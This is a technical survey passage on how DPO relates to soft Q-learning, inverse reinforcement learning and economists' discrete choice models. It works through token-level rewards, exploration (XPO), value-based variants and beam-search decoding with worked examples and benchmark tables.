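Rafailov and colleagues cite two earlier uses of the equation that links a log ratio to a reward and a change in soft value. One is path consistency learning, the algorithm in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes that the rewards are known and adjusts a policy and a value function until they satisfy the telescoped equation over a stretch of experience.

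The other is coherent soft imitation learning, which Watson and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses the equation in the opposite direction, first training a policy to copy the expert and then using the log ratio of that policy to an earlier one as the reward. The trained policy is already optimal for that reward by construction, so it gives reinforcement learning a consistent starting point for improvement from new experience.

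### What changes for text

| Method | Training data | What the loss adds up | Source of the soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | Expert demonstrations | Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], after applying φ | Log-sum-exp of Q, or a separately trained policy if actions are continuous |
| Inverse Preference Learning | Compared segments and unlabeled behavior | Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] | A separately fitted value function |
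| Contrastive Preference Learning | Compared segments | Discounted log-probabilities or log ratios | None needed |
| Token-level DPO | Compared complete responses | Log ratios | Cancels |

The robotics methods assume a discount factor below 1, which keeps values finite and unique in a process that may never end. Text generation doesn't need a discount because responses end, and DPO's telescoping sum works only without one.

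The expected next value is also easier to compute for text generation. No average over next states is needed, because the current prefix and the chosen token determine the next prefix. The soft value at that next prefix is a log-sum-exp over a finite vocabulary, which a program can compute from the logits there, up to an arbitrary additive constant in the logits.

Finally, the softmax of the logits is already the policy, so DPO needs no separate stage to extract one. Rafailov and colleagues write that the earlier methods "still require an additional loop of reinforcement learning optimization". This is true of Inverse Preference Learning and of IQ-Learn with continuous actions, but with a finite set of actions, IQ-Learn also optimizes a single function. The difference in that case is that DPO removes the next-state value, which remains in IQ-Learn's loss at every step unless φ is linear.

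### The economists' version

Economists arrived at the same equations with a different explanation of why choices look random. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person repeatedly picks from a short list, such as keeping a car or trading it in, while taking the future into account. The person always picks the best option, but part of each option's payoff is visible only to them, so their choices look random to an outsider.

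In the late 1980s, John Rust assumed that the hidden parts have an extreme value distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. He showed that the expected value of the best option is then the log-sum-exp of the Q-values, and that the choice probabilities are their softmax. The spread of the hidden parts plays the role of β. As Rawat and Rust stress, these are the same Q-values and probabilities as in soft Q-learning, although the decision-makers in the economic model place no value on entropy or on a reference policy.

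In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used the inverse of this relation:

β log π(a|s) − β log π(a'|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a').

An economist can estimate the left side from how often people choose each option, without re-solving the Bellman equation for every candidate reward. The log ratio gives the same differences for a language model, after accounting for the reference policy.

Differences between Q-values do not determine the rewards. To recover them, economists usually assume that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In a 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction, for example, the anchor action was to stop reading, with a reward of zero.

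This works in the two-token example. Suppose we know the optimal policy and the reward of token B at each prefix: 0 at the prompt, ln 10 after A and 0 after B. The log ratio of B after B is ln(1/6), so V*(B) must be ln 6. The log ratio of B after A is zero, so V*(A) must be ln 10. At the prompt, B has a log ratio of ln(3/4), so V*(prompt) = ln 6 − ln(3/4) = ln 8. These values and the log ratios then give the correct reward for token A at each prefix. In text, the assumption that only the last token earns a reward similarly fixes the soft value of every unfinished prefix, up to one constant per prompt.

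If the anchor is wrong, the model can fit behavior perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. Rawat and Rust's extreme example is the "trivial estimator", which sets the reward equal to log π(a|s). It fits every observed choice but differs from the true reward by a change in value. DPO's implicit token reward is this estimator with a reference policy included.

Economists cannot accept a reward that has absorbed future values, because they want to predict behavior under new conditions. One team estimated car buyers' preferences under Denmark's very high new-car tax, then calculated that a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions. A reward that included future values from the old tax system would give the wrong forecast. A DPO-trained model usually keeps generating text under the same transition rule, so the absorbed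 values cause no problem unless someone reuses its log ratios as rewards under a different transition rule.

### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

If preferences carry information about a Q-function, demonstrations should too. *Beyond Imitation* proves that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of IQ-Learn. Without discounting, and with φ(x) = x, the IQ-Learn objective for one demonstration of N tokens is

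Σ [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s₀),

with t running from 0 to N − 1. The objective subtracts the value of every prefix exactly once, so one can pair each value with the token chosen there. The value of the finished response is zero, and what remains is Σ [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t)]. With β = 1 and no reference policy, each term is the log-probability of a token. The total is the log-likelihood of the demonstration, which is exactly what supervised fine-tuning maximizes.

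The proof is correct, but setting φ(x) = x removes the penalty that made IQ-Learn's reward unique, so every shaped version of the reward fits equally well. *Beyond Imitation* also proves that the error in the recovered reward is at most a constant times the error in the policy. That theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, so it doesn't cover the fine-tuning case, which has no penalty.

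The interpretation also depends on how people write demonstrations. Suppose writers produced AA, AB, BA and BB in the proportions 10:10:11:1. Fine-tuning would learn the same policy and the same differences in total reward as DPO learns from comparisons. But the writers would have to produce the worst response, BB, once in every 32 attempts, a frequency that reflects exactly how bad it is. Fine-tuning datasets usually leave out bad responses, so they contain little information about how much worse one bad response is than another.

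*Beyond Imitation* tests whether the recovered rewards are useful. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 100,000 demonstrations and then continued with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes each token more or less likely according to the total reward that follows it. A token's reward was the log ratio of its probabilities under the fine-tuned model and a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting model to the fine-tuned one on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with a score of 50 meaning no change.

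| Model | Full method | Whole reward at the last token | Soft values left in the reward | No halfway checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2 | 54.6 | 52.9 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 40.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 48.1 |

Giving each token its own reward helped every model, though only Mistral gained much. The last column, which leaves out the halfway checkpoint, is harder to reconcile with the theory. The reward there is the plain log-probability that appears in the proof, yet training on it made all four models worse. The researchers attribute this to response length, because log-probabilities are never positive and so a shorter response tends to score higher.

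If we take the halfway checkpoint as the reference policy and set β to 1, the fine-tuned model is already optimal for the successful reward. The improvement from further training presumably comes from using a weaker penalty, which moves the model further in the direction that the second half of fine-tuning had taken it. This technique is useful, but its success isn't evidence that the reward matches what the demonstrators valued.

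Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, reach a similar conclusion through a different derivation. They look for the policy whose prefixes and tokens best match the expert's while staying close to the base model. The loss depends on how the mismatch is measured, and they obtain supervised fine-tuning by using total variation. Garg and colleagues, however, restrict rewards to a fixed range when they use total variation. Log ratios are unbounded, so the derivation works only without that restriction.

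In the resulting loss, the term for the base model is a constant, so the loss doesn't keep the policy near its starting point. Wang and colleagues suggest compensating with a lower learning rate. They cut the usual rate by a factor of 4 for Llama-3-8B and 20 for Mistral-7B, then trained both models with DPO as before. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares answers with those of a strong model, the length-adjusted win rate after DPO rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. But with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy, Mistral's score on Arena-Hard fell from 22.6% to 14.9%. A lower learning rate could also help for reasons unrelated to rewards, such as less overfitting.

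The alternative losses test the theory more directly because they keep the missing term. Models fine-tuned with them scored slightly worse on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO but better after it, reaching about 20% for Llama and 23% for Mistral. So the fine-tuned model with the highest score isn't always the best starting point for preference training.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the log-sum-exp of a fine-tuned model's logits behaves like a soft value. They fine-tuned Llama-3 separately on each quarter of a dataset and had each model score the intermediate steps of solutions to 500 mathematics problems. The four rankings agreed almost perfectly and correlated positively with those of two other models. But the arbitrary shift in the logits could produce this agreement, since all four models started from the same weights and probably inherited similar shifts. Wang and colleagues assume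 that the shifts vary less than the values do. Comparing the scores with how often each partial solution leads to a correct answer would have been a stronger test.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) return to the older approach in *rePIRL*, training a separate reward network in alternation with the policy. They argue that a log ratio can serve as a per-step reward only under strong assumptions, including that each step's reward equals the change in value it causes. This assumption holds in the token-level derivation when the whole reward arrives at the end. A separate network can also represent rewards for the steps themselves, such as one for concise reasoning.

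Wu and colleagues used demonstrations written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with four solutions for each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems. Training Qwen3-4B to copy these solutions reduced its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.5% to 25.7%. Training with the learned reward raised it to 41.6%, compared with 39.3% for PRIME, a method that uses log ratios as step rewards, and 38.4% for reinforcement learning on correct answers alone. The comparison with copying is not entirely fair, because they also rewarded correct final answers and added the model's own correct solutions to the expert data. In a separate test on a smaller model, however, the learned reward alone raised accuracy on one of the benchmarks by 13.6 percentage points, so the demonstrations contained usable information about rewards. Learning from that information required a second network and about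 1.4 times the training time of reinforcement learning on answers alone.

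## What DPO training recovers of the optimal Q-function

If a DPO-trained model contains a Q-function, it is natural to suppose that DPO is a form of Q-learning. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent learns one step at a time. It takes action a in state s, observes the reward and the next state s', and moves its estimate Q(s,a) toward a target, r(s,a) + V(s'). The agent computes V(s') from its own current estimates, which is called bootstrapping. The difference between Q(s,a) and its target is the Bellman error. As the estimates improve, the agent acts on them and collects new experience.

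DPO fits the difference between two sums of log ratios, one for each response, to a preference label. It has no bootstrapped target or per-step loss, and in its standard form it trains only on responses in the dataset. Its gradient pushes up the log-probability of every token in the chosen response with equal weight, regardless of how much that token affected the preference. DPO can still recover the optimal soft advantages, but only under conditions that real training does not fully meet.

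### Normalization instead of backups

In Q-learning, updates called backups carry information about later rewards to earlier states. The forward solution of the two-token example worked this way. It used the soft value of the prefix B, ln 6, as the Q-value of B at the prompt.

DPO never makes this transfer. If labelers compare only BA with BB, and the policy stores separate probabilities for each prefix, the probability of B as the first token stays at 1/2, when the optimum is 3/8. (A real network shares parameters between prefixes, so this probability would probably drift, in a direction that the comparisons do not control.)

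Adding comparisons of BA with AA and of AA with AB fixes the ratios between all four response probabilities. Because these must sum to one, the first token's probability then reaches its optimum as well. That probability is a factor in the probability of every response that begins with the token, so fitting the totals for whole responses and normalizing was enough, without any update that copied a value from a longer prefix to a shorter one.

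### Bellman errors in the DPO loss

Xie and colleagues nevertheless analyze DPO as a method that reduces Bellman errors without computing them. They take any function f(s,a) as a candidate Q-function and define its soft value V_f and its policy π_f by the usual formulas. The log ratio of each token is then f(s,a) − V_f(s). Adding and subtracting r(s,a) + V_f(s') and summing over a response gives

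total log ratio = total reward − V_f(prompt) + Σ [ f(s,a) − r(s,a) − V_f(s') ].

Each bracket is the Bellman error at one token. If f is Q*, every error is zero and the equation reduces to the telescoped identity. For any other f, the gap between two responses' log ratios equals their reward gap plus the gap between their summed Bellman errors. The DPO loss is lowest when the log-ratio gap equals the reward gap, which happens when both responses have the same summed error.

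This argument is correct, but it concerns only the sum of the Bellman errors over a response. Consider the optimal policy in the example, with the whole reward at the last token, and let f be the policy's own log ratios, so that V_f is zero everywhere. The Bellman errors are 0.22 and −2.30 for the two tokens of AA, and −0.29 and −1.79 for those of BB. They sum to −ln 8, or −2.08, for each of the four responses, so the DPO loss is at its minimum even though every individual error is nonzero. Adding the right soft value to f at each prefix would remove the errors without changing the policy. DPO cannot distinguish these two versions of f, for the same reason that it cannot detect shaping.

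Zhang distinguishes two losses. One squares the sum of a response's token errors, and the other squares each error before summing. Both have the same perfect fit, but their gradients differ away from it, and the second requires the soft value of every prefix. DPO resembles the first, with a logistic loss in place of the square, and IQ-Learn is more like the second.

### Why passive sampling can fail

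Xie and colleagues used their analysis to study online DPO, which repeatedly samples two responses from the current model, obtains a preference label and refits the model. They call this passive exploration because nothing encourages the model to try unusual responses.

Suppose β is 0.01 and the better of two possible responses has a reward 1 higher than the other, but the reference policy produces it only once in 100,000 attempts. The optimal policy multiplies the better response's odds by e^100, so it produces that response almost every time. But until the model samples the better response, every training pair compares the worse response with itself, so the log ratios cancel and training does not change the policy.

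Xie and colleagues prove that for any β below about 0.087 there is a two-response problem of this kind. In that problem, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in its first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds scores at least 1/8 below the best achievable. They say the same holds for DPO on a fixed dataset. The bound is about 36 billion rounds at β = 0.005 and 134,000 at β = 0.01, but only 6 at β = 0.05, a value used in practice. The theorem is a worst-case result for small penalties and poor reference policies, and it doesn't imply that a typical DPO run needs billions of comparisons.

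### Exploratory preference optimization

Their remedy, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), adds one term to the DPO loss:

α Σ log π(ỹ),

where the sum runs over responses ỹ sampled from the reference policy and α > 0 sets the strength of exploration. Minimizing this term lowers the probability of responses that the reference already produces. In each new pair, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the reference. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring adequately.

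The term implements optimism, the standard principle of acting on the most favorable view of the world that the data allow. For the optimal policy, a response's reward minus its log ratio equals the soft value of the prompt. Lowering the log ratio of a response with a given reward therefore raises the value that the policy implies for the prompt. The preference data constrain the gaps between responses already compared, so the probability has to go to untested responses. The policy has then found a good response if there is one among them, and otherwise the next label corrects the mistake.

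The guarantee for XPO reads, up to a constant factor,

shortfall ≤ (V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √( C log(|Π|T/δ) log²T / T ).

The shortfall is how far the best policy found falls below the optimum in expected reward minus KL penalty. T is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies the model class can represent, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. R_max bounds the total reward, and V_max bounds the implicit reward. C, the coverability, is the smallest number for which a single distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the highest probability any policy in the class gives it. In the two-token example, C is at most 4 because the uniform distribution gives each response a probability of 1/4.

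The bound improves on passive sampling by avoiding a factor of e^(1/β), but its other factors can still be very large. With a reward range of 5, e^(2R_max) is about 22,000, and Xie and colleagues regard exponential dependence on the reward range as unavoidable under the Bradley–Terry model. Without further structure, the only limit on C is the number of possible responses. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a non-convex loss, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as β shrinks.

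For text, this guarantee depends little on interpreting DPO as Q-learning. The central step of the proof uses only total rewards and total log ratios, and the 2023 derivation also gives the equation that connects them. The token-level analysis matters more for other deterministic processes, where the learner may not know the transitions in advance.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO by training a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B over three rounds. It scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for DPO with the same amount of data. On GSM8K it scored 76.0, compared with 72.9. They caution that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 percentage points between repeated runs, so the gains on the two chat benchmarks could be noise.

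### When recovery is exact

Zhang gives conditions under which log ratios equal the optimal soft advantages at every prefix. Transitions must be deterministic, and the reward must arrive at the end. The training data must cover every feasible response, the model must be able to represent the optimal policy, and training must reach zero loss. The theorem concerns least-squares regression on known rewards, with the normalizing constant β log Z(x) also known.

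The result carries over to DPO with some changes. The comparisons must connect every pair of responses to the same prompt, directly or through a chain of other responses, and the labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model. Training must then reach the lowest possible loss, which is above zero. DPO doesn't require the normalizing constant as an input, because it is determined by the fact that probabilities sum to one.

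**Coverage.** Suppose labelers compare BA with BB and with AA, but never see AB. The loss is lowest when BA, BB and AA have probabilities in the ratio 11:1:10, whatever the probability of AB. The probability of starting with A could be from 45% to nearly 100%, depending on AB's share. Increasing that share lowers the probability of every response in the data, including the chosen ones, without changing the loss. XPO's extra term would favor giving AB more probability, so the model would soon sample it and obtain a label. Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset relies on the network to generalize sensibly from the responses in the data.

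If the model cannot make the second token depend on the first, it cannot represent the optimal policy, and DPO no longer finds even the best policy the model can represent. With equal numbers of all six possible comparisons, the DPO-trained policy would start with A 71% of the time, while the representable policy that does best on the penalized objective starts with A 65% of the time. Changing the mix of comparisons would change only the 71% figure.

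A partly trained policy is still optimal for some reward, but generally not for the labelers' reward. If training stopped when every log-ratio gap had reached half its correct size, the policy would be optimal for the labelers' reward with β twice as large. But nothing in real training makes all the gaps approach their correct sizes at the same rate. The bound from Blondel and colleagues covers approximate solutions, but requires small logit errors at every prefix.

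Scarce labels cause a related problem. If BA beats AA in the only label for that pair, and no other comparison offsets this, the training loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap grows. The loss therefore has no minimum, even though the true gap is 0.095. In practice, the learning rate and stopping point determine how large the gap becomes.

### Three different value functions

Several recent methods add an explicit value to the log-ratio identity. Their results are benchmark scores, which measure how well the trained models answer but provide little evidence about whether the values are accurate.

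Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, work with mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The usual method there, GRPO, compares the rewards of several responses to one problem and assigns the same advantage to every token of a response. VIMPO obtains a separate advantage for each token without training a critic. Its central equation, without discounting, is

β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s) + β KL(s),

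where KL(s) is the divergence between the two policies' next-token probabilities at s. The last term is absent from the soft Bellman derivation. It appears because V here is the ordinary value, the expected future reward with no deduction for the KL penalty. The soft value of a prefix is the policy's average Q-value minus β KL(s), so replacing it with the plain average leaves the penalty as a separate term.

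V(s') also omits the KL penalties for later tokens, so a policy that satisfies this equation is generally not the optimum that DPO is designed to reach. Kang and colleagues chose this value to avoid estimating those penalties.

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different value function, the average reward that follows if the reference policy completes the response. The table applies each definition to the two-token example, where the value of the prefix A is ln 10, or 2.30, in every case.

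| Value of a prefix | Value of B | Probability of starting with A | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value | 1.79 | 62.5% | DPO |
| Expected reward under the improved policy | 2.20 | 52.6% | VIMPO |
| Expected reward under the reference policy | 1.20 | 75.1% | *TokenRatio* |

VIMPO overestimates the value of B because it leaves out the penalty for favoring A as the second token. This error is probably small with VIMPO's actual settings. Its β is 0.0005, so even a total divergence of 100 would give a penalty of only 0.05, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

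VIMPO's value loss is

½ [ Σ (β log ratio − β KL) − (R − R̄) ]²,

where the log ratio is written here without its usual factor of β, R is the response's reward and R̄ is the average reward of the responses sampled for the same problem. This loss squares one sum per response, so it has no bootstrapped target either. The method then uses each token's β log ratio − β KL as the advantage in a PPO update. The reward does not enter that update directly. It reinforces changes that the policy has already made, which helps if the log ratios are accurate and could amplify errors if they are not. In an ablation, training without the PPO update was slower but kept the model closer to the reference.

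Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, VIMPO averaged 39.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.4% for GRPO. With a quarter of the training rewards flipped at random, VIMPO scored 35.9% after 200 steps and GRPO scored 32.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, and VIMPO was not compared with PPO using a trained critic, the obvious alternative for token-level credit.

### Preferences between individual tokens

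*TokenRatio* also changes the preference model. At each position, it compares the next tokens of the chosen and rejected responses and assumes that the Bradley–Terry model applies to their Q-values. The two tokens usually follow different prefixes, so the prefix values don't cancel. One version of the method learns the missing baseline with a small additional network, and the other replaces it with an estimated KL term.

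The method's weakness is that its proof of optimality assumes labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for individual tokens, but labelers judge whole responses. Labels that follow the model for complete responses don't generally follow it for individual tokens. In the example, if the reference policy generates the pairs, a response that starts with A beats one that starts with B 69% of the time, while the token-level model predicts 75%.

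Llama 3 8B averaged 70.4 and 70.5 on six general benchmarks when trained with the two versions, and 66.2 with DPO. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the near tie to the versions' shared token-level objective. The result supports that objective as a training method, but such benchmarks cannot show whether the model learned the right preference for each token.

### Distilling a teacher's values

*Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ko and colleagues, 2025) uses a large DPO-trained teacher model to help train a small student. The teacher's soft value V_T at each prefix is the log-sum-exp of its logits. The student's loss is the DPO loss with α[V_T(s') − V_T(s)] subtracted from each token's log ratio, where α sets the teacher's influence.

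These terms telescope, and the value of the prompt cancels between the two responses, leaving only α times the teacher's value at the end of each response. So although the method computes a value for every token, the student's loss has only one adjustment per pair. That adjustment would be zero if the teacher's value were zero at the end of every response, as the token-level derivation requires.

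Kwon and colleagues argue that the optimal policy doesn't change because the sum depends only on the starting and ending states. But in text, the ending state contains every token of the response, so the teacher's value can differ between finished responses, and shaping can then change the optimal policy. The teacher's end value also includes the arbitrary shift in its logits.

The method still improved the student. With Llama-3.1-8B as teacher and Llama-3.2-1B as student, the student scored 3.97 on MT-Bench, where another model grades the answers, up from 3.70 with DPO. It is less clear that the teacher's values caused this by identifying better responses. Used alone, the teacher's term scored the chosen response higher in only 25.8% of pairs. Kwon and colleagues point out that this is higher than the 19.6% for log-probabilities, but random guessing would be right half the time. When they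 replaced the soft value with the gap between the probabilities of the teacher's two most likely tokens, which has no basis in the Bellman equation, the student scored 3.90.

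## The prediction about beam search

Rafailov and colleagues also made a prediction about decoding, the process of choosing text from a model's probabilities. They argued that searching for the most probable response under a DPO-trained model is equivalent to searching for a high-reward response using a value function. If so, anyone with such a model could run that search by changing one line of code, without training a separate value network.

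### Beam search and value-guided decoding

The simplest search is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. It can miss a good response that starts with a less likely token. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping k prefixes, called beams. At each step it extends every unfinished beam with every possible next token, adds the new token's log-probability to the beam's score and keeps the k highest-scoring results. With k = 1, this is greedy decoding. Finished responses are not extended, but they still compete with the other beams for the k places. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a version that stops when the top-scoring beam is a finished response.

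Value-guided decoding searches the same tree of prefixes but keeps the ones that a separately trained value network, similar to PPO's critic, scores highest.

### What likelihood search maximizes

Suppose a search has extended the prompt s₀ by K tokens to reach the prefix s_K. Rafailov and colleagues score this prefix by adding up each token's reward and β log π_ref, then adding the soft value of what is still to come:

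score(s_K) = Σ [ r(s_t,a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] + V*(s_K),

with t running from 0 to K − 1. Rearranging the equation for a token's log ratio gives

r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) = β log π*(a|s) + V*(s) − V*(s').

Over K tokens the soft values telescope to V*(s₀) − V*(s_K), and the second of these cancels the value at the end of the score. What remains is

score(s_K) = V*(s₀) + β Σ log π*(a_t|s_t).

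V*(s₀) is the same for every response to the prompt, so the value-guided score and the log-likelihood under π* rank all prefixes identically, including prefixes of different lengths. Any search procedure that depends only on this ranking makes the same choices with either. (The 2024 paper prints V*(s₀) with a minus sign, which is harmless because a constant doesn't affect the ranking.)

In the two-token example, the prefix A has a score of ln ½ + ln 10 = ln 5. The likelihood formula gives the same answer, ln 8 + ln(5/8) = ln 5.

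For a finished response, the score is the total reward plus β log π_ref(y|x), so likelihood search can return a worse response that the reference policy produces more often. The earlier pair of responses had reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 1. The better response is more likely under the optimal policy only if its reward advantage of 1 exceeds β ln 4, which requires β below about 0.72. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces the worse response 60% of the time, and likelihood search would always return it. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025) derive the general condition and stress that this happens even when the reward is exactly right.

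The reference term also penalizes length. Twenty extra tokens, each with a reference probability of 37%, lower the score by 20β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 2, which equals the reward gap at which labelers choose the better response 88% of the time. A longer response can outscore a shorter one only if its extra tokens add enough reward or are almost certain under the reference policy.

The equivalence is exact for π*, but it doesn't guarantee that a more thorough search will find better text. Even a perfect search may choose text with a lower reward because the reference model gives it a higher probability. A trained model is optimal only for the reward implied by its log ratios, and that reward matches the labelers' only under the demanding conditions for exact recovery.

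### Why one beam may not be enough

In the two-token example, greedy decoding starts with A, which has probability 5/8, and then picks either second token, which gives a response with probability 0.3125. Beam search with two beams keeps both A and B, extends them to all four responses, and finds BA, which has probability 0.344.

Greedy decoding fails here even though the soft values are exact. The exponentiated scores of AA and AB are 2.5 each, so the prefix A has a total of 5. Those of BA and BB are 2.75 and 0.25, so B has a total of 3. Greedy decoding therefore picks A and misses BA, the highest-scoring response. The soft value pools all the continuations of a prefix, which is correct for a policy that samples among them, but a search returns only one response, so having two good endings under A doesn't improve its result.

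The number of beams needed to find the best response can grow exponentially with response length. Suppose responses have 20 tokens, each either A or B. Every response that starts with A has a reward of ln 10, one response that starts with B has a reward of ln 11, and the rest have a reward of 0. Until the last token, every prefix that starts with A outranks the unfinished best response. After 19 tokens there are 262,144 such prefixes, so beam search needs 262,145 beams.

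Little is lost in that case, because the best reward is only 0.1 higher. But Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, point out that even with exact soft values, a method designed to maximize reward can earn less than one designed to sample from the optimal policy. The 20-token example shows this if we raise the best response's reward to 15.25. B then has a soft value of ln 9, still below A's ln 10, so greedy decoding starts with A and earns 2.30. Sampling from the optimal policy finds the best response 42% of the time and earns 7.6 on average. (Two beams would also find it.)

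Rohatgi and colleagues also studied errors in value estimates. When a program samples token by token with a separately trained value function, small errors can compound until a long response is far from the intended distribution. They prove that this doesn't happen if the estimates are the exact values for some other reward. Unlike a separate value network, a DPO-trained model always meets this condition, because its probabilities sum to one at every prefix. However, the result covers sampling, not a search for the highest score, which selects for responses whose scores are too high.

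### The summarization experiment

Rafailov and colleagues tested beam search on Pythia 2.8B, trained with DPO on Reddit TL;DR summarization data at three values of β. For 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 compared the model's summary with the one labelers had preferred. Using five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over a single beam, which the researchers consider comparable to published gains from search with a trained value function. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers.

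With 256 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real. The reason more beams made the summaries worse is less clear.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, then optimized against the second model by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n samples. Too much optimization lowers the gold score because the second model is an imperfect proxy and optimization increasingly exploits its errors. On this account, a wide beam search finds responses that the DPO model's implicit reward overrates.

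*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study with the same model family and dataset, makes this plausible. The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes with DPO and two related losses, using seven values of β. As the models moved further from the reference policy, win rates rose and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty (small β) often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The researchers also regressed the log ratio of sampled responses on their length and found that length explained more of it in smaller models. If the implicit reward partly measures length, searching harder for reward should produce longer summaries.

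A DPO-trained model can also put substantial probability on responses that appear in no training pair. In one study's toy version of text generation, this happened after training on a single preference. A search for the most probable response could easily end up at one of these responses. However, the study varied how far training moved the model, not the number of beams used for decoding.

### The same pattern without preference training

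Beam search also fails on models trained without preference labels. Stahlberg and Byrne devised an exact search for machine translation, which is guaranteed to find the model's most probable output, and used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. The table shows how the search method affected BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

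| Search method | BLEU | Length relative to the human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 |
| 10 beams | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 |

So quality rose with a few beams and collapsed with a more thorough search, although no learned reward was involved. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) cites eight studies of this "beam search curse", many of which attribute it to a bias toward short sentences.

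A good model's most probable output can be bad. Yoshida and Goyal (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a tiny amount of noise in the training data is enough to cause this. If one training summary in a thousand were blank, an accurate model would give the blank summary a probability of 0.001, while a good 30-token summary in which every token had a probability of one half would have a probability of about one in a billion. The problem persists in larger models. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that the most probable outputs of LLaMA models are still often empty, especially for open-ended requests, though the non-empty ones from instruction-tuned versions are usually good.

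Wide beams made translations shorter but made the summaries in the DPO experiment longer. This favors the over-optimization account, because the reference term in the score penalizes length and something has to outweigh that penalty. But repetition or length normalization could also explain the longer summaries, without a learned preference for length. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that beam search on ordinary language models produces bland text or repetitive loops. Once a loop is established, each further repetition is nearly certain, so it barely lowers the beam's score. Many programs also divide a beam's score by its length. Stahlberg and Byrne found that with this correction, going from 10 to 30 beams made translations slightly longer instead of shorter.

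The experiment compared only DPO-trained models. The natural control is to run the supervised fine-tuned model, before DPO, with the same beam widths and length settings. If its summaries also improved with five beams and then became long and poor with more, the learned reward would not be needed to explain either result.

One could also split the score of each summary into its two parts, the total log ratio and β log π_ref. If over-optimization is responsible, wider beams should keep raising the log ratio as quality falls. If ordinary degeneration is responsible, most of the increase in score should come from the reference term. Both causes could contribute, since the search maximizes the sum of the two terms.

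### Later tests of likelihood search

Later studies have mostly failed to reproduce the gain. Berdoz and colleagues ran standard beam search on 3-billion-parameter Llama models they had trained with DPO on three preference datasets. Reward model scores varied slightly with the number of beams but never improved meaningfully. This is the closest thing to a replication, although the tasks were general requests instead of summaries.

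*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested beam search on four chat models. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Beams | Ordinary sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 16 | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 4 | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4 | 34.4% | 34.9% |

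Two separate reward models gave beam search a lower average score in all four cases. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rewards implicit in the language models don't match the judge's preferences well. Meta did not train these language models with DPO alone, so they are an imperfect test of the prediction.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, searched over whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. The search generated k next steps for each of k beams and kept the k best of the k² candidates. One version scored candidates by perplexity, a length-averaged measure of how improbable the text is under the model. The other used a process reward model, a separate network trained to predict whether a step is correct. On 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic, going from one beam to four changed accuracy as follows.

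| Model | Scored by perplexity | Scored by a process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

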